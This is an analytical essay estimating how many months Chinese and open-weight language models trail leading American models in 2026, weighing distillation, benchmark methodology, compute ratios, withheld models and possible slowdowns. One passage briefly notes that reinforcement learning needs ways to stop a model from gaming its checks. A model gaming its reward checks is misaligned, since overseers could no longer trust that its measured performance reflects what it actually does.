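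Anthropic has the best view of how others use Claude, but it also competes with these labs and campaigns for tighter export controls. Its forecast combines the effects of distillation and access to chips, so we can't tell how many of the 12 to 24 months it attributes to distillation, which could be a minor factor.

Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial. It can help a lab a great deal with a skill the lab has no training process for, but much less with other skills. The best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, which a lab can't copy from another model's answers. The lab's own model has to attempt each problem so that training can reinforce the attempts that worked, and producing these attempts takes most of the compute.

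DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, by reinforcement learning without any worked examples of reasoning. At each step the model attempted 32 problems 16 times each, producing about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its score on the AIME math competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, almost as high as the finished R1's. Claude's answers provide neither this practice nor the other things a lab needs for such training: problems with checkable answers, ways to prevent the model from gaming the checks, and the ability to keep hundreds of chips working together.

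A lab that lost access to American models would also have substitutes. It could pay experts to write worked solutions, as American labs do, or sample many answers from its own model and train on the best ones. It could also train on the outputs of a strong open-weight model. These alternatives cost more or work less well, but a capable lab would very likely keep progressing with them.

This is a good argument against calling distillation the core of Chinese AI, but it doesn't show that the effect is small. Good examples from a stronger model can give reinforcement learning a better starting point, which saves compute even if the lab could have managed without them. A rival's model can also grade answers during reinforcement learning, and Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude this way. R1-Zero isn't a pure example of learning without help either, because its base model's training data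 included answers from OpenAI's models that had been posted on the web.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, separate homegrown capabilities, which come from China's own compute, talent and data, from capabilities derived from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers, purchased environments for reinforcement learning and the use of American models to speed up research, as well as distillation. They single out distillation because it may have a significant effect and would be comparatively easy to reduce.

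How much a follower relies on distillation rather than its own research matters for predicting what would happen if American labs slowed down. A follower that relies on distillation can keep training on the outputs of the leader's existing models during a slowdown. But in a small mathematical model of catch-up, a lab that mostly copies takes nearly twice as long as one that mostly does its own research to catch up with a leader that has halted.

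### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most direct test would be to train two copies of the same base model with the same total compute. One would train first on a rival's outputs, and the other on examples from experts or from the model itself. Both would then get the same reinforcement learning. If the first copy was well ahead before reinforcement learning but only slightly ahead afterwards, Lambert would be right that distillation mostly provides a head start. If it stayed well ahead on a broad set of new tests, Anthropic's view would look much stronger.

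The researchers would need to pre-train the base model on text from before chatbots became common, or filter out AI-written pages, because otherwise both copies would already have learned from other models. They would also need to repeat the test at several amounts of compute. They could then measure the saving directly as the extra compute the second copy needs to match the first.

Changes in access could provide a natural experiment. If a leader blocked all distillation on a known date, labs that had relied on it heavily should then fall behind labs that had used it little. According to Anthropic's February figures, MiniMax had about 87 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, so comparing their progress before and after the block would be informative, although the labs differ in many other ways.

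The effect might take a long time to appear. Suppose that, in the small model with its original numbers, distillation accounts for half of all leakage and suddenly stops. The follower's lag would eventually double from 4 months to 8, but after six months it would be only about 5. An extra month is hard to distinguish from normal variation in release dates, so an early finding of no effect wouldn't mean much.

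The labs could answer the question sooner by publishing evidence more informative than another count of exchanges. Moonshot or Alibaba could disclose what share of its training data came from American models and how its models performed without that data. Leading labs often distill their own models into smaller ones, so they could publish how much compute this saves when the smaller model learns from text alone.

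## Measured lags between leading and following models

If a leader cut off one channel of leakage, the lag should eventually grow. Lags are also the most direct evidence of how far behind the followers are. But estimates for models released in 2026 range from about a week to eight months, partly because people compute lags differently.

### Counting back from a release

Raschka starts from the day a model's weights became public and looks back to the first day on which a public closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps) had the same score or a higher one. Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 337 on September 1, 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, so the lag was 64 days. Other open-weight models had these lags on the day their weights came out:

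| Model | Developer | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

The measured lag depends on the end date. Customers could use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service from October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The lag is 52 days counting to that day and 93 days counting to December 3, because a lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind on December 3.

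A follower's average lag over time is longer than its lag at release, because the lag grows until its next release. If a follower released a model every 100 days and was always 64 days behind at release, its lag would reach 164 days just before the next release and average 114 days.

Scores also rarely match exactly, so the blogger scaling01 (2026) gives the lag as a range in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. On the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5, released 37 days earlier, so the lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months. Raschka's method always counts from the newer of the two models and so gives the shorter lag.

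### The main estimates

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To do this, Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply scores on it rise with ability, then finds the ability level that best explains each model's results. Using this index, Epoch AI found that American labs developed every frontier model from 2023 to late 2025, and that the best Chinese model was seven months behind on average. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4, and was never shorter than four months.

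Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged behind leading models by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. It later estimated an average lag of four months for January to May 2026.

The open-weight lag was less than half the Chinese lag over nearly the same period, even though most leading Chinese models are open-weight. Part of the reason is that the open-weight series includes American models such as Llama 3.1. The rest of the difference probably comes from a looser rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. For the Chinese series, Epoch AI treats two models as equal if they are within one point of each other. For the open-weight series, it recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.

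If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the 2026 lag grows from four months to six. The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. It averaged 8 points in 2026, and Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that speed, 8 points take

8 / 14 × 12 = 6.9 months

so six or seven months is a better reading of these data than four.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divided the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and timed how long open-weight models took to pass the first closed model of each era. This time roughly halved from one era to the next. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

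Followers can copy each new era's first breakthrough faster while the average lag stays steady, because the leaders also move on faster. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with frontier releases every 213 days in the first era. However, three eras are too few to establish a trend.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

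| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models | January 2023–October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Same, looser rule | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Same, stricter rule | January–May 2026 | 6 months on average |
| Cloutier and colleagues | First closed agent models and the open-weight models that passed them | April–June 2026 | 4.8 and 6 months |
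| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and the American frontier | June 2026 | 6 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed frontier | November–December 2026 | 2 to 3 months |

### Why one model can have several lags

Much of the disagreement remains even when everyone measures the same model. The next table adds three sources. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied Raschka's method to the Intelligence Index. *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (Axios, 2026) reported how Kimi K3 did on Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. The third source is the developers' own claims. Some of the lags are calculated from the release dates of models that a source names as equals.

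| Model | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests that DeepSeek chose | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai's own comparison, for coding | 0.6–2 |
| GLM-5.2 | Intelligence Index | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's cybersecurity tests | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's tests overall | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | Arena votes on text | 0.2 |
| Kimi K3 | Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 |
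| Kimi K3 | Raschka's index, counting to the release of the weights | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3 | Preliminary ECI score | 4.4–5.3 |

Apart from the Arena votes, developers' own tests give the shortest lags. A developer can choose benchmarks on which its model does well and can also train for them. Cloutier and colleagues point out that labs can improve their scores on a public benchmark by building practice tasks that closely resemble it. They write that Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but that they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

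CAISI built a private benchmark, PortBench, so that labs couldn't practice for it. The test requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. CAISI also committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent on PortBench and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On a partly private test of abstract reasoning, they scored 46 and 79 percent. But on three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek's model was never more than three points behind.

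To combine such results, CAISI uses a method from school testing. The chance that a model solves a task is

1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

and the computer looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time is one that GPT-5.5 solves about 93 percent of the time.

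The privacy of some benchmarks explains only part of the difference, however. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did badly on a public cybersecurity benchmark, scoring 32 percent to GPT-5.5's 71. The mathematics competitions may hide a real difference because both models score close to 100 percent. CAISI also ran the models with simple, general-purpose agent software and a limited budget, and some of them might do better with software designed for them.

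Cybersecurity seems to be a weakness of the followers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American test in which models had to turn 41 known software flaws into attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British estimate that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a cybersecurity lag of six to seven months in October 2026, and a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling furniture from photographs.

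Followers have caught up more on coding than on most other measures. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extrapolated the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on December 3. Dborin didn't take this very seriously, because the average lag over 18 of Artificial Analysis's measures had stayed flat at just under five months. Open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind on coding to one or two, but had slipped back a little on most other measures. According to scaling01, coding and agent tasks make up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index, so the index gives a lot of weight to the gains in coding.

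In late October the extrapolation seemed like it might hold. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese commentary, reported that K3.1 Pro had cut the gap between open and closed models on that index from 12 points to 3. But by December 4 the gap had returned to 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), though Artificial Analysis may have changed the index in between. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the day when, by the extrapolation, it should have been zero.

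About half a year is probably the best single estimate of how far the best Chinese and open-weight models trail the leading models in general ability in 2026. The lag is shorter in everyday coding and may be a little longer in cybersecurity.

### American rivals, open-weight developers and Chinese labs

People often use "followers" for three overlapping groups: American labs that are temporarily behind, developers of open-weight models, and Chinese labs. The lags in the next table are calculated from the scores and dates in Epoch AI's data.

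| Model | Developer | ECI score | Earlier model with at least that score | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic (American, closed) | 149.9 | GPT-5 | 109 days |
| Muse Spark | Meta (American, closed) | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 days |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic (American, closed) | 156.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 days |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot (Chinese, open-weight) | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 days |
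| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba (Chinese, closed) | 149.1 | GPT-5 | 236 days |

The scores have margins of error of several points, so a lag of two months could easily be zero or four. Still, the American labs were closer to one another than to the Chinese labs. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the highest score passed from Google to OpenAI, then back to Google, then to OpenAI again. No Chinese lab led at any point in these data.

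Alibaba's lag suggests that releasing weights isn't what holds Chinese labs back, since Qwen 3.6 Plus was closed and still nearly eight months behind. Amazon's lag suggests that being American and rich isn't enough to keep up. Amazon's Ergo came out four weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights and scored 14 points lower on Raschka's index. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro also ranked above Meta's new Muse Wonder on the Intelligence Index in October. Its score of 55 was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53.

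A lab's rank therefore depends on more than its country, its budget or whether it releases its weights. But the lags among American labs give a rough idea of what to expect when rivals have plenty of compute and work near each other. If those lags are two to four months and Chinese labs trail by five to eight, then having less compute and being farther away together account for only a few extra months.

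### Leakage and compute as explanations of a steady lag

A steady lag is what we would expect if knowledge leaked strongly, because the gap equation settles at a constant lag. But a steady ratio of compute produces one too. Suppose that all labs use the same methods at the same time, and that capability depends only on effective compute, meaning the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently the methods use it. Let R be the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and E the factor by which effective compute grows each year. The lag in months is then

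12 × ln R / ln E

If compute and efficiency both triple every year, E is 9, and a tenfold disadvantage in compute means a lag of about a year. The table gives the lag for other illustrative values. The last column shows the effect if distillation, or another saving available only to the follower, cuts its disadvantage from tenfold to fourfold.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lag with a tenfold disadvantage | Lag with a fourfold disadvantage |
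|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 12.6 months | 7.6 months |
| 25 times | 8.6 months | 5.2 months |
| 50 times | 7.1 months | 4.3 months |

This calculation assumes that the follower gets every method on the same day as the leader. Even then, the follower would be months behind. With a tenfold compute disadvantage, it would lag by only half a year if effective compute grew a hundredfold every year. If growth is slower and the lag is still half a year, the follower must have some other advantage, or its true disadvantage must be smaller than tenfold.

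Epoch AI's estimates of training compute suggest the same. They cover only the compute used to train each model, not the lab's whole budget, and the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute (10²⁵ operations) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 50 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 0.42 | 146.5 |
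| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 0.58 | 148.2 |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the training compute. If methods become three times as efficient every year, that progress would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.7 in that time, leaving a factor of nearly seven unexplained. Moonshot may have found better methods of its own, trained on other models' outputs or tuned its model to the benchmarks, and the estimate of GPT-5's training compute may be too high. Probably more than one of these is true, but only training on other models' outputs would be a spillover.

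Epoch AI concludes in its essay on compute-poor labs that compute matters most for who can compete at the frontier. It expects efficiency to narrow a tenfold gap several times over but probably not to close it, though another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that. Its evidence includes the spending gap between Anthropic and the two Chinese labs, and the fact that labs with a lot of compute made most of the big discoveries, including the transformer, the laws that relate a model's size to its performance, and reasoning models. Some of these discoveries also save more compute for labs that have more of it. Compute-poor labs do have one advantage, which is that a risky idea wastes less money if it fails in a small training run than in a huge one.

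The essay also argues that the lag has stayed steady because the compute gap has. This is plausible but weakly supported. The gap in training compute between American and Chinese models has grown somewhat. Epoch AI thinks the overall gap hasn't changed much, but it calls this a weak guess because it lacks good data on total budgets. Even with perfect data, a steady lag and a steady compute gap would give no evidence that one causes the other.

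Comparisons between labs suggest that a large amount of training compute is necessary for leading but much less important for staying half a year behind. Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5 and scored lower, so a lot of compute doesn't guarantee a good model. Half a year later, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with about a ninetieth of its training compute. But no lab in Epoch AI's data has reached the frontier without a lot of compute.

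Autumn 2026 was a partial test of whether Chinese labs depended on distillation, but it did not settle the question. American companies strengthened their defenses against distillation, and 佘 describes more than two months in which Chinese labs released fast, cheap models but no flagships. Many people took this as proof of dependence, while 佘 sees the later release of Kimi K3.1 Pro as the clearest counterexample. But Franzen reports that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July, so it built on whatever Moonshot had learned from other models before the new defenses. Moonshot could also have collected other models' answers before the defenses were strengthened and used them in the autumn. A model that a Chinese lab trains from scratch in 2027 would be a better test.

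### Models that leaders keep to themselves

All of these lags compare public models. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview, a model stronger than any on public release at the time, from February 24, 2026. Anthropic gave selected outsiders access on April 7, and the public got the comparable Claude Fable 5 only on June 9, 105 days after the staff. If Fable 5.1 spent as long inside the company, Kimi K3.1 Pro was really about five and a half months behind when its weights came out, not two. (The true figure would be somewhat lower, since Moonshot also had its model before releasing it.)

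Leading labs have held models back before. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 was released 218 days after its training ended, about twice the delay they estimate for Mythos. A constant delay adds the same amount to every lag, so it doesn't affect the trend. A growing delay would make the lag between public releases shrink while the real lag stayed the same or grew. It would also cut off leakage, because rivals can't train on the answers of a model they can't use, and may not know what it can do.

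In July, scaling01 suspected that this was already happening. The essay said Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up only because Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, and predicted that talk of catching up would end once they were released. Both came out in September. In October, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index to their 53, and it matched Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index. These results are good evidence against the prediction, although scaling01 regards the Intelligence Index as a measure of everyday usefulness and trusts the ECI more.

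The same essay projected from the trend in Moonshot's ECI scores that Chinese labs would reach the level of Mythos Preview on December 23, 2026, or 8.6 months after that model's limited release. By October 23, 6.5 months after the release, K3.1 Pro had already passed Fable 5 on Raschka's index, and Fable 5 is within about a point of Mythos Preview on the ECI. The indexes differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it doesn't suggest that withholding models had slowed the followers much by then.

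### Models that help with research

A leader can also use its best models to help develop the next ones. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought these gains might be noticeable but were not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. If it does, the gap between the leader and its followers could widen even if the ratio of their compute stays constant.

The leader's advantage from AI assistants depends on how much better they are than the follower's. By October 2026, the gap between public models had almost vanished for coding help. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4. Earlier in the year, scaling01 placed Kimi K3 level with Fable 5 at writing fast low-level code for AI chips, a task that directly speeds up experiments. The leaders' advantage must therefore come mostly from models they haven't released and from having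 more chips to run copies of their models.

A small difference in speed widens the gap slowly. Suppose the leader and the follower both now gain 14 ECI points a year, and AI then speeds up the leader by 20 percent and the follower by 10 percent. The gap would grow by 1.4 points a year, and an 8-point gap would take almost six years to double. If AI instead sped up the leader by 100 percent and the follower by 50 percent, the gap would grow by 7 points a year and double in about 14 months.

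### A wider gap in compute

Epoch AI expects the compute gap between American and Chinese labs to grow in the near term. American companies are building data centers that each cost tens of billions of dollars, while export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry limit Chinese labs. Smuggled and rented chips narrow the gap, and Chinese chipmakers may catch up later. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said that the gap with American AI may be widening. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls, the state of chip supply and the crackdown on distillation.

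Nine months is a reasonable size for such an effect. The lag formula uses only the logarithm of R, so doubling the compute gap from tenfold to twentyfold lengthens the lag by 30 percent, from seven months to about nine. A shortage of chips for big training runs would explain the long pause in Chinese flagship releases as well as a loss of distilled data would. But K3.1 Pro's short lag shows that at least one Chinese lab had not yet fallen that far behind.

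### A deliberate slowdown

Leaders could also slow down on purpose. 佘 remarks that the big three American labs talked about slowing frontier AI in the autumn of 2026 while releasing one flagship model after another. In September and October, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon. Public releases through October gave no sign of a slowdown, but they don't show when the labs began training their next models.

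A short delay by the leader would not change much. At 14 ECI points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, a fifth of the 8-point gap between closed and open-weight models. A follower would gain even that much only if it kept improving at the same rate with less to copy.

During a long halt, the usual ways of measuring a lag would start to give different results. Suppose the leader stops on January 1 and a follower six months behind matches its score on July 1. Raschka counts from the first day on which a closed model had that score, January 1, and so gets a lag of six months for two models that are equally good. Epoch AI counts from the latest day on which the best closed model was no better, July 1, and so gets a lag of zero. The gap in points would be a safer measure of whether a follower was catching up during a halt.
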